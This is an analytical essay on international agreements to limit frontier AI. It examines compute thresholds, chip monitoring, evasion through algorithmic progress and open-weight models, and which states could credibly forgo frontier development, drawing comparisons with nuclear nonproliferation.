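The MIRI Technical Governance Team expects the chips of states outside the agreement to wear out and become obsolete, while export controls stop those states from replacing them. But if a fifth of a hidden stock failed in a year and training became three times as efficient, the remaining chips could still do more than twice as much as the full stock could a year earlier. It is therefore important to count chips early, before a stock small enough to hide is sufficient for dangerous training.

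### Lower limits, smaller clusters and less research

In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett of MIRI lists 15 ways in which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. They fall into four groups: states lose track of chips, thresholds stop working, someone builds or releases a dangerous model, or politics prevents an agreement. Barnett considers four reversible, including states' refusal to allow inspections. He thinks five are almost impossible to reverse. One is continued algorithmic progress, since governments cannot make people forget a cheaper method.

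The obvious response to cheaper training is to lower the compute thresholds. MIRI's draft would let the head of its technical body do this at once, though after 30 days the change would need the approval of both the United States and China. If training efficiency tripled each year, the threshold for banned training would have to fall from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP in a little over four years to keep up. If efficiency rose tenfold each year, it would have to fall that far in two. The ban would then cover training runs that Scher and colleagues now regard as harmless. Universities and companies would have to stop training modest models or seek exemptions like those the draft offers for medicine and self-driving cars.

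Violators could evade a lower training threshold by using unmonitored chips, so governments would also have to reduce the permitted size of unmonitored clusters. With threefold annual gains, the limit would have to fall from 16 H100s to a single chip in two and a half years. In 2025, 16 H100s cost about $500,000, and few individuals owned that many. A single chip cost about $31,000, which many small firms and laboratories can afford. Inspectors would have far more places to search, and each search would intrude more on ordinary users. If the trend continued long enough, consumer computers would become dangerous. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those and think it would be morally wrong to try.

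Limiting research would slow the efficiency gains that undermine the ban. If restrictions reduced the yearly gain from threefold to 1.5-fold, the ban would keep a 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP model out of reach for about 15 years instead of 5.7. Barnett thinks governments would need some such restrictions to restrain AI for more than a few months. Progress can also jump without warning. MIRI cites an estimate that the transformer alone brought a 7.2-fold gain, or about two years of average progress, so a single paper could eliminate a threshold's comfortable margin.

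Compute limits would not slow this research much by themselves. A cap of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of the innovations in Barnett's earlier study, and the draft would leave 16 unmonitored. Barnett concluded that American export controls were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival states. His findings make the MIRI team's reply to one objection less reassuring. The team admits that algorithmic progress in a state outside the agreement could cancel out the members' advantage in chips, but says this would take a state with little compute many years. That may be right if good ideas also need testing at scale, but otherwise the state's shortage of chips offers less protection than the team supposes.

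Governments would have to verify restrictions on research by watching people. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, and propose interviews, checks on where researchers work, protection for whistleblowers and resident auditors in some organisations. They cite the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946 as a precedent. It made certain nuclear information secret from the moment anyone produced it, even outside government, and American courts have never settled whether that rule is constitutional. AI research is also much more open and commercial than bomb design, and Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "controversial and normally a bad idea".

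Barnett adds that researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and that states may not let inspectors into classified programmes. Controls on human researchers would also become much less effective once AI systems could do the research. And restrictions would not remove methods that are already public, including those DeepSeek published for V3 and R1.

Research limits are therefore both the most valuable part of MIRI's design and the hardest to enforce. Belfield's agreement has no such limits. He admits that withholding chips gives excluded states a reason to look for algorithms that need less compute, and DeepSeek's engineers did much of their work on V3 to get around the slow links between chips made for export. He also thought smuggling was relatively small, but Epoch AI later estimated that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's computing power.

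### Capability without a forbidden training run

Developers can also improve a model after training by letting it run longer on each problem, as R1 does. A threshold on training compute doesn't capture this practice, called inference scaling. Barnett notes that if dangerous results require a lot of inference compute, only large clusters could produce them, which would already be supervised. Inspectors would then have to know what the chips were being used for, which is harder than checking for large training runs.

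MIRI's draft agreement permits the use of existing models because Scher and colleagues thought, in August 2025, that these models could not contribute much to building superintelligence. They warned that monitoring would become harder the longer governments waited. In June 2026 the United States cut foreigners off from Anthropic's Fable 5, so it evidently no longer considered access to the best models harmless. An agreement signed now might have to control the use of some models from the start.

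Distributed training creates a different gap. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes between a developer that spreads a run over several of its own clusters and a project that pools volunteers' computers. Both have become more practical because new methods need less communication between sites. Assuming no loss of efficiency, five clusters of 16 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a year, and 17 could repeat V3's run. MIRI's draft would make such a run illegal because it treats chips that work together as one cluster wherever they are, but each site would look like a permitted one.

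Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, since training large models requires a lot of it. Governments could also reduce the permitted cluster size again, or ask internet providers to look for traffic from distributed training, though a skilled adversary might disguise it. At declared sites, inspectors could restrict the links between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and slow ones outside it. The slow connections would be enough for answering users' questions but not for training a model across groups. None of these measures stops a state from linking hidden clusters. Kryś and colleagues still consider export controls useful, rightly, because distributed training lets a state combine the chips it has but doesn't provide more of them.

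Open-weight models are the most direct way around a training limit, because a state can have the capability without training anything. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute, according to Scher and colleagues, and developers had released many of them openly. MIRI's draft does not try to recall these models, but it bans further training on them beyond 10²³ FLOP to prevent anyone from improving them substantially.

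R1 is a good test of whether that limit is low enough, because DeepSeek made it by training V3 further. This further training took 147,000 chip-hours, including those for the experimental R1-Zero. At the average speed of V3's training, that is about 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP, slightly above the limit. The true figure could be below the limit, since reinforcement learning tends to keep chips less busy. Turning an ordinary chatbot into a rival of o1 therefore took roughly the limit's amount of compute in January 2025, and with better methods it would now take less.

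Sixteen H100s could supply the same chip-hours in just over a year. Memory would be the main obstacle, because the 16 permitted chips have 1,280 gigabytes in total, enough to hold V3's weights but probably not everything the chips must store while training it. Running a finished model is easier. Barnett puts the weights of the top open models at around one terabyte, so a cluster that MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored could hold one.

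If a developer released a model that was dangerous to use, chip controls would no longer contain its capabilities. Barnett considers such a release almost impossible to reverse. Even if a developer kept the model private and later agreed to delete it, other states could not verify that no copies remained. DeepSeek's decision to give R1 away may therefore matter more for this kind of bargain than V3's low training cost.

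### How long a bargain could last

DeepSeek's record gives little reason to doubt that chip controls can be introduced. The company trained V3 on American-designed chips that a registry could have tracked, and it was still short of advanced chips in 2026. Middle powers depend even more on foreign suppliers. The United States and its allies still control the most important steps in making chips, so they could start Belfield's registry without waiting for other countries.

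V3 weakened the assumption that a strong model requires an enormous and conspicuous data centre. It was trained on a cluster too small for satellites to detect reliably, yet it came close to the best models of its time, and methods have improved since. Any agreement to contain a fixed capability would have to tighten its rules almost as soon as it took effect. Barnett warns that governments could pass the point of no return without noticing, because nobody can predict how many untracked chips are too many or what a new model will be able to do.

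The tools for verification may not be ready in time. Treaty inspectors would ideally rely on chips that securely record their own use. Ansari cites an estimate that the leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms and another four years to get them into enough data centres, for a total of five and a half to eight years. Even at threefold yearly gains, MIRI's ban would no longer prevent the development of a model equivalent to one trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP after 5.7 years, so it would probably fail before the chips were in place. At any of the faster rates, it certainly would.

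Governments could start sooner by sending inspectors to data centres and switching off chips whose use they cannot verify, as MIRI proposes. This would cost more and reveal more commercial and military secrets. But waiting for less intrusive technology would use up most or all of the time in which a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is worth enforcing.

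## Which states could credibly be asked to forgo frontier AI

As long as the leading American companies keep advancing, China is the only country close enough to the frontier to give up much by forgoing it. Middle powers would give up little, because few of them would reach it anyway. If the United States and China stopped as well, the frontier would no longer move, and several middle powers could reach it within a few years. They could then ask for much more in return for their restraint.

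### When a request is credible

A state can credibly be asked to forgo frontier AI if it could otherwise build it, other states can check that it hasn't, it values what it receives in return more than the chance it gives up, and it has good reason to expect the other side to keep its word.

The NPT addresses the last three by making its benefits conditional on IAEA safeguards, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes. Inspectors account for all the nuclear material in a country and use seals and cameras to detect tampering. But *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) points out that the agency cannot punish violators. Its board can refer a violation to the UN Security Council, and member states have to carry out any sanctions. An AI agency with the same powers would also depend on its strongest members for enforcement, although chip suppliers could punish violators by refusing to sell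 to them.

A state's ability to reach the frontier determines whether it meets the first condition and largely determines whether it meets the third. Suppose a government values having its own frontier models at $500 billion, and trying to build them would cost $50 billion. If it has a one-in-five chance of success, the attempt is worth about $50 billion after costs, and the government won't give it up for less. If the chance is one in fifty, the expected benefit before costs is only $10 billion, and a sensible government would stay out without payment.

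How much a government asks for in return for forgoing frontier AI depends on how likely it thinks it is to succeed in building it, whether or not it is right. A government that thinks DeepSeek built a frontier model for $6 million will overestimate its own chances and ask for too much. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Trager et al., 2024) describes related effects in earlier models of such races. A competitor that overestimates its rival may put too much into capability and take more risk, while one that learns it is far behind may drop out. Accurate figures about DeepSeek's costs and chips would therefore reduce what states ask for, at least those far from the frontier.

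### Sharing technology with a laggard

*The IAEA Solution*, by political scientist Robert Trager and Eoghan Stafford, models when a leader and a laggard can agree to avoid a race. In the model, two competitors develop a technology that mostly benefits its owner but can harm both if it fails. The laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. If the leader breaks the deal, the laggard can resume the race.

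A simplified version with invented figures shows how such a deal depends on the distance between the two. Let p be the laggard's chance of winning a race and S the difference in value between winning and losing. Then

the laggard accepts if v ≥ p × S + n, and
the leader offers a deal if c ≤ p × S + a.

Here *v* is the shared technology's value to the laggard, and *c* is the leader's loss from sharing it. The laggard's own research would also bring it a net gain of *n*, apart from the chance of winning, and would expose the leader to accidents with a loss of *a*.

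With S = 100, v = 30, n = 5, c = 15 and a = 5, the laggard accepts the leader's offer if its chance of winning is 25% or less, and the leader makes an offer if that chance is 10% or more. A laggard with a 40% chance would rather race. One with a 2% chance would also race, because it expects to gain more from its research than it spends, but the leader has too little to fear from it to offer anything. Stafford and Trager's main result is that when the rewards of winning are high, the two can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small.

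Higher stakes shift the range towards weaker competitors. If S rises to 200, the leader makes an offer to a laggard with a 5% chance, but a laggard with more than a 12.5% chance refuses. But a leader that mainly fears accidents will make an offer however far behind the laggard is, if the laggard's accidents would harm the leader more than sharing would.

Each side uses its own estimate of p. A state whose real chance is 2% will get an offer if it persuades the leader that the chance is 15%, but it will turn the offer down if it believes its chance is 40%. The belief that anyone could copy DeepSeek could therefore produce a bargain if the leader holds it, or prevent one if the state does.

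Stafford and Trager also explain why sharing technology can work where payments fail. Once the laggard has fallen far behind, the leader has no reason to keep paying, so a laggard that foresees this will refuse the deal at the start. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume racing, which gives the leader a reason to honor the deal. The deal can hold even if neither side can monitor the other perfectly.

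*Output Insecurity and Ownership Disputes as Barriers to Technology Diffusion* (2022) presents a less encouraging model, in which a leader and a laggard divide their resources between production and arms. It finds that the leader might refuse to transfer a general-purpose technology, a description that fits AI well. Stafford and Trager's bargain works best if the leader can separate the technology it shares from the technology it wants the other side to forgo. That is hard with general-purpose AI, since the same system can help to design a medicine or break into a network.

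### What the leaders could offer

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe 2024) proposes that the United States and its allies regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of safe AI and use export controls to stop non-members from undercutting them. Other states could join if they accepted the same rules, and could choose from benefits such as subsidised use of frontier models, help with adapting models to local needs, reserved computing capacity, training and cash. O'Keefe wants the likely recipients to help design the package from the beginning. A member that broke the rules would risk expulsion and the loss of access to frontier hardware and software.

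O'Keefe's plan would let members develop frontier AI under safety rules, so it requires less of them than forgoing it altogether. That makes it easier to accept for a state like France, which would not have to close Mistral. The plan also gives such a state a path to the frontier that it could later use to bargain or to leave.

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), a study from Britain's Centre for the Governance of AI, distinguishes between sharing the means of developing AI (such as chips, data and expertise), access to finished systems, and the money those systems earn. Some supporters want benefit sharing to help poorer countries' economies grow, and others want it to give those countries more control over their technology. Leading states may also use it to win partners for export controls or safety rules.

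Dennis and colleagues list five possible problems with benefit sharing, several of which matter for this kind of bargain. Sharing may be redundant if the market spreads the benefits anyway, since nobody would then give up much to receive them. It may increase risk by giving more people access to dangerous systems. A powerful state may also use it to coerce others, because a country that relies on a foreign model cannot easily refuse further demands.

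*Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on American strategy, proposes ways to limit the risk. The United States could offer models one to three generations behind its best, models built for a single purpose such as health care, or monitored access that it could withdraw at any time. These precautions reduce the value of the offer. A government can already download a free Chinese model that trails the frontier by several months, and an American model two generations old may be no better.

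The same essay distinguishes benefit-sharing, such as cheap access to a model, from power-sharing, which changes the balance between giver and recipient. Power-sharing could mean giving a state unmonitored access to the United States' most advanced systems, or a say in how it develops or uses them. The essay argues that a state asked to close a serious AI programme would probably want some power in return, because it could otherwise end up with nothing if Washington broke its promise.

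None of these proposals resolves the conflict between guarding against a recipient that defects and protecting the recipient if the leader does. O'Keefe warns that a recipient could leave the agreement and keep the chips or model weights it had received, so he wants benefits that a defector cannot exploit. But in *The IAEA Solution*, the laggard's ability to resume racing gives the leader a reason to keep its commitments. Access over the internet satisfies O'Keefe because the supplier can turn it off, but for the same reason it gives the recipient no protection.

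### The cut-off of June 2026

Governments soon saw how easily the United States could withdraw such access. According to the Carnegie Endowment study *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026), Anthropic announced that it would extend access to Mythos, its most advanced model, to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Less than two weeks later, in June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, a more limited public version.

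The Indian Express' *Don't bet on an AI trickle-down* recounts that Anthropic complied by suspending both models for everyone, including Americans. The government lifted the restrictions from 1 July. It also temporarily kept OpenAI from releasing GPT-5.6 to the public.

Leicht attributes the order to domestic worries about cybersecurity. He says the administration chose export controls because they were the strongest tool available at short notice, and that it did not seriously consider the effect on allies. If he is right, the episode damages promises of access more than a deliberate punishment would have, because keeping to an agreement can protect a state from punishment but not from a decision that has nothing to do with its conduct.

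The damage is limited, since the restrictions lasted only weeks and no treaty had guaranteed access to Mythos. The order also hurt American users, which probably helped to end it. But allies may lose this protection. The Indian Express reports that at the G7 the United States proposed to reserve frontier models for "trusted partners". A system that sorts customers by country would let Washington cut off one ally without affecting American users.

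*Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests several ways to make promises more believable. The two sides could write them into a treaty, have an international body check compliance, or place valuable assets with a third party that would hand them over if one side defaulted. They could also move in small, reversible steps. China, for example, might halt part of its AI programme without dismantling it, so that it could restart if the United States broke the agreement. Chips already installed on its own territory would give a middle power similar protection.

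Even these methods may stop working if AI becomes powerful enough. The essay acknowledges that a country with a decisive lead might be able to break nearly any promise with few consequences. Other states need only suspect this to refuse a deal, so an agreement would be easier to reach early, while every party still needs the others.

### When forgoing is costly

How much a state gives up also depends on the frontier premium, the advantage of the best models over cheap alternatives. Winter-Levy and colleagues combine this premium with the speed of progress to get four scenarios: Chokepoint World, Tiered Access, Transform or Die, and Adopt for Advantage.

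In Chokepoint World, progress is fast and the premium is large. Greater computing power brings dramatic gains, the leading laboratories find ways to prevent distillation, and the United States keeps its lead in chips. The United States can then restrict its best systems and has reason to do so. Forgoing frontier AI would do a country the most harm in this scenario, because its opponents could have far better cyber and military tools. But a middle power is also least likely to build a frontier model in this scenario, so the option it gives up may still be worth little.

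If the premium is large but progress is slow, a promise to stay out is easier to keep. The state has time to see whether the leaders keep their side of the bargain, and it can restart its programme without having missed several generations of models. If the premium is small, a state gives up little by staying out, however fast progress is, because free or inexpensive models do nearly everything the best ones do. For the same reason, the leaders' main inducement, access to their models, is almost worthless. If the premium is small and progress is fast, a state gains more from putting new models to use quickly than from training its own.

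A large premium also makes the leaders less willing to share. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* explains that a great power that sees AI as a decisive military resource will guard it from third parties as well as from its main rival. Promises of access therefore become less reliable as the recipients' need for them grows.

The situation in late 2026 was between these extremes. Open-weight models trailed the frontier by about four months on public tests and by more on private ones, and the best American models were clearly ahead in difficult software and cyber work. A hospital or tax office could do without those better models, but an army or intelligence service might not want to.

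### If the leaders stop too

Most of this reasoning assumes that the leaders carry on. In the worldwide halt proposed by the researchers at MIRI, the United States and China would stop as well, and middle powers would matter much more. The lag formula gives a rough idea of how long the two could stop on their own before somebody else caught up. If a follower has 1/k of the compute behind the best existing model, raises its own compute m-fold each year and improves its efficiency e-fold, it needs

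ln k / (ln m + ln e) years.

If the leaders halted, a follower with a hundredth of their compute, roughly Mistral's position in 2026, would take two years to catch up without adding chips, provided efficiency improved tenfold a year. If efficiency improved threefold a year, it would take a little over four years, or two and a half if the follower also doubled its compute every year. The allied project that could have a sixth of OpenAI's research compute by the end of 2027 would need nine to twenty months. Followers would probably progress more slowly than this once the leading companies stopped publishing and selling better models, but a halt by the two leaders alone might last only a couple of years.

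Other countries would also affect whether the leaders stayed in the agreement. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) argues that if a state outside an agreement gained a realistic chance of overtaking its members, this could count as a fundamental change of circumstances. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, such a change can justify withdrawal if the parties did not foresee it. Because this danger is foreseeable, Finke prefers an explicit right to withdraw with four months' notice, about the time it took to build the fastest-constructed frontier data centre.

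Finke assumes that the NATO members and China sign. That would leave out India, Japan, South Korea and the Gulf states, which are among the countries most likely to catch up. But he expects the signatories to press such countries to join, and they would have good reason to pay for it.

### The conditions applied to groups of states

| Group | Could it follow a moving frontier? | Could it reach a halted one? | Can others check its restraint? | What it would probably want |
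|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Yes, four to seven months behind | Yes, probably within a year | With difficulty | Equal limits on the United States |
| Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan, South Korea | Only in a joint effort | Probably, in a few years | Fairly easily | Security and protection from cut-offs |
| UAE, Saudi Arabia | Only with American consent | Yes, if suppliers let them use their chips | Fairly easily | Chips and data centres |
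| France, Britain, Canada, India | At a year or more, or jointly | France soonest, India later | Fairly easily at large sites | Guaranteed access and a say in the rules |
| Most other states | No | Only much later | Easily for large sites, hardly for small ones | Cheap access and aid |

China clearly meets the first condition but has trouble with the others. It has millions of chips, some smuggled and many that outsiders can't trace to an owner, so inspectors would have to rely heavily on its cooperation. In Stafford and Trager's model, its gap with the United States may also be too small, since a country four to seven months behind has good reason to think it could still win. China is very unlikely to give up its programme for discounted access to American models that Washington could switch off. The only realistic request is a mutual limit, under which the United States would also hold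 back. O'Keefe, whose core group consists of American allies, leaves open whether China should be a member.

The countries that supply the chip industry have more to offer as enforcers than as potential builders. Controls on compute cannot last without ASML in the Netherlands and TSMC in Taiwan. Winter-Levy and colleagues conclude that this kind of leverage is valuable in almost every scenario, and most valuable in those where AI poses the greatest threat to middle powers.

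However, using that leverage would be risky. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan depend on the United States for their defence, and Chatham House considers alignment with a superpower the most rational choice for some states facing acute security threats. A threat by Taiwan to stop supplying Nvidia would not be very credible. These countries could more plausibly ask for a formal role in deciding export controls. O'Keefe expects they may want procedures to restrain "the unilateral impulses of more powerful member states".

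The Gulf states have money and electricity but can't reach the frontier without their foreign suppliers' permission. Writing for the Atlantic Council (2026), Bilal Baloch, a partner at a venture capital fund in Abu Dhabi, reports that Gulf sovereign funds put more than $23 billion into AI and digital infrastructure in 2025. He sees this capital as a source of independence, but concedes that the Gulf states must buy their chips and frontier models from the United States and China. Because these suppliers can withhold the chips, they don't need to offer the Gulf states much in return for a promise not to misuse them.

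In practice, the Gulf states already have a limited bargain of this kind. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, advises the US government to keep building data centres with the UAE and Saudi Arabia under safeguards that prevent either country from overtaking the United States in compute. Large data centres used partly by American companies are also easy to inspect. The Gulf states would be the easiest of the groups to hold to an agreement, but they would give up little that they could achieve alone.

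Among middle powers, France has the best claim to an independent route to frontier AI. Dennis and colleagues counted only the United States and China as frontier AI states in January 2025 but noted that companies in France, Canada and the UAE were trying to reach the frontier. Mistral has since come within perhaps fourteen months of it. France therefore has an existing programme to give up, and other states could observe that programme because Mistral's larger data centres are hard to hide. But France's losses would include a company that its government regards as a national asset, and after June 2026 a promise of access to American AI would be a poor replacement.

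Canada's Cohere has not published enough to show how capable a model it could build. Britain has many researchers at Google DeepMind, but Google owns the laboratory and much of the relevant compute is American, so a British promise to forgo frontier AI would cover less than the country's talent suggests. Both countries would have more to give up if they joined a joint project. A coalition with a believable plan could ask for much more in return than its members could separately, which gives Washington a reason to make offers to individual members before the plan is far advanced.

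India is a harder case. Its largest national model used a fifth of V3's training compute, but the country has a great deal of engineering talent and could buy many more chips. It also has a long record of rejecting unequal treaties. It never joined the NPT, which it considered discriminatory, and it went on to build nuclear weapons. India would probably object to any agreement that let the United States and China keep frontier AI while requiring India to forgo it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended treating India more favourably than the Biden administration's chip rules did, and using chips to make deals with states that could side with either the United States or China. That approach suits India better than asking it to forgo frontier AI permanently.

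The remaining states have no independent path to the frontier, so a promise not to pursue one would mean almost nothing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Race Worth Winning* suggests that middle powers in general are free of a race they were never going to win. That seems right for Switzerland or Indonesia. Such states could usefully promise not to host large clusters for others, not to shelter developers who leave countries with stricter rules, and not to reproduce dangerous models once that becomes cheap. The last promise matters more every year and would be the hardest for inspectors to check, because the clusters could be small.

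### States that gave up nuclear weapons

About 40 countries have had the technical ability to build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them. Most of the others had their own reasons for stopping, and access to civilian technology was rarely enough to persuade them by itself. Sweden ran a weapons programme after the Second World War and dropped it in the 1960s. South Korea stopped its efforts in the 1970s under American pressure, including threats to the alliance that protected it. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them and joined the NPT in 1991, as its security improved and apartheid was ending.

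These cases support the first condition. Each country had a path to nuclear weapons, so its restraint was meaningful, and South Korea in particular had a valuable alliance to lose. They also show that a state need not be a superpower for its renunciation to matter. South Korea's AI programme is too weak to give it the same bargaining power today, unless the leaders in AI halt or South Korea joins a larger project.

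Ukraine is the most discouraging case for a state that relies on promises. In 1994 it agreed to give up the Soviet warheads on its territory, although it had never had full operational control of them. In return, it received fuel for its nuclear power stations and assurances from the United States, Britain and Russia that they would respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022. Ukraine had given up the warheads as agreed and had no quick way to replace them.

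A state that renounced frontier AI would find it harder to reverse course than one that renounced nuclear weapons. A bomb based on old designs still works, so a country with nuclear material and trained engineers can go decades without building one and still be able to. Japan is widely thought to be in this position. A state that stopped adding compute while AI leaders continued would fall a further five to seven months behind each year, if efficiency improves three- to tenfold annually. After a few years, its threat to resume development would no longer worry anyone. The leader could slow this decline by sharing technology, but only if it shared the knowledge needed to train models and not just access to them.

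Forgoing frontier AI could also hurt a country's economy more than forgoing nuclear weapons, which add nothing to economic growth. Frontier AI may add a great deal, and O'Keefe notes that AI chips have far more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium. The NPT's civilian benefits compensated states for giving up a military technology, but the frontier AI that a state would be asked not to build is itself the main source of the benefits it wants.

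Even in the nuclear case, shared civilian technology can help a weapons programme. *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* describes a long dispute over whether the IAEA regime has done more harm than good, in which critics attack the exchange of peaceful technology for restraint. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. A government that receives chips and expertise in training models could divert them far more easily, since running a permitted model and training a forbidden one may use the same hardware.

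Timing also weakens the comparison. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Boudreaux argues that the NPT became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. He thinks a similar AI agreement is unlikely until the major powers agree on what stability would mean. By then, middle powers may have lost whatever ability they now have to build frontier AI, or better methods may have given that ability to many more states.

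### Whether a bargain would entrench two powers

A common objection is that such an agreement would make a temporary American and Chinese lead permanent. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* notes that plans built around a "club" of advanced states risk deepening global inequality, and that critics say the same of the nuclear regime. The NPT's five recognised nuclear powers promised to work towards disarmament, but more than half a century later all five still have their arsenals. Middle powers have good grounds to doubt a similar promise about AI.

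Supporters can reply that most countries would lack frontier AI even without an agreement, and would then have no guaranteed benefits and no vote on the rules. This is a fair argument for Indonesia or Brazil, but a weaker one for the EU, which could afford a serious attempt if its members agreed. It also assumes that the benefits would arrive.

A halt that also binds the leaders is less unequal, because nobody may build the next generation of models. Yet the two leaders would keep the best existing models, and under MIRI's draft, both would have to consent to any lasting change to the compute limits. Smaller members would have no equivalent veto. A fairer version would give them copies of some of the models the leaders are allowed to keep, and seats on the body that sets the limits. This would be power-sharing as *Sharing the AI Windfall* uses the term.

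Middle powers could also negotiate together. Anirudh Suri, writing in Hindustan Times, thinks a bloc including India, France and Japan could threaten to switch to open-weight models or European-designed chips if Washington restricted access. The threat to use Chinese open-weight models is believable because many companies already use them. Replacing Nvidia's chips would take years, so that threat would be weaker. Suri's bloc would have more influence over the terms of access than over whether the leaders in AI stop developing frontier models.

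A time limit would partly answer the objection. Finke recommends a fixed period, after which an organisation set up at its start would specify the conditions for safely resuming development. States could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances. A middle power might then give up its option only for some years. But if the leaders kept advancing during that period, the middle power would be much further behind when it resumed. A state with a real path to the frontier should therefore make a temporary promise only if the leaders accept limits for the same period.
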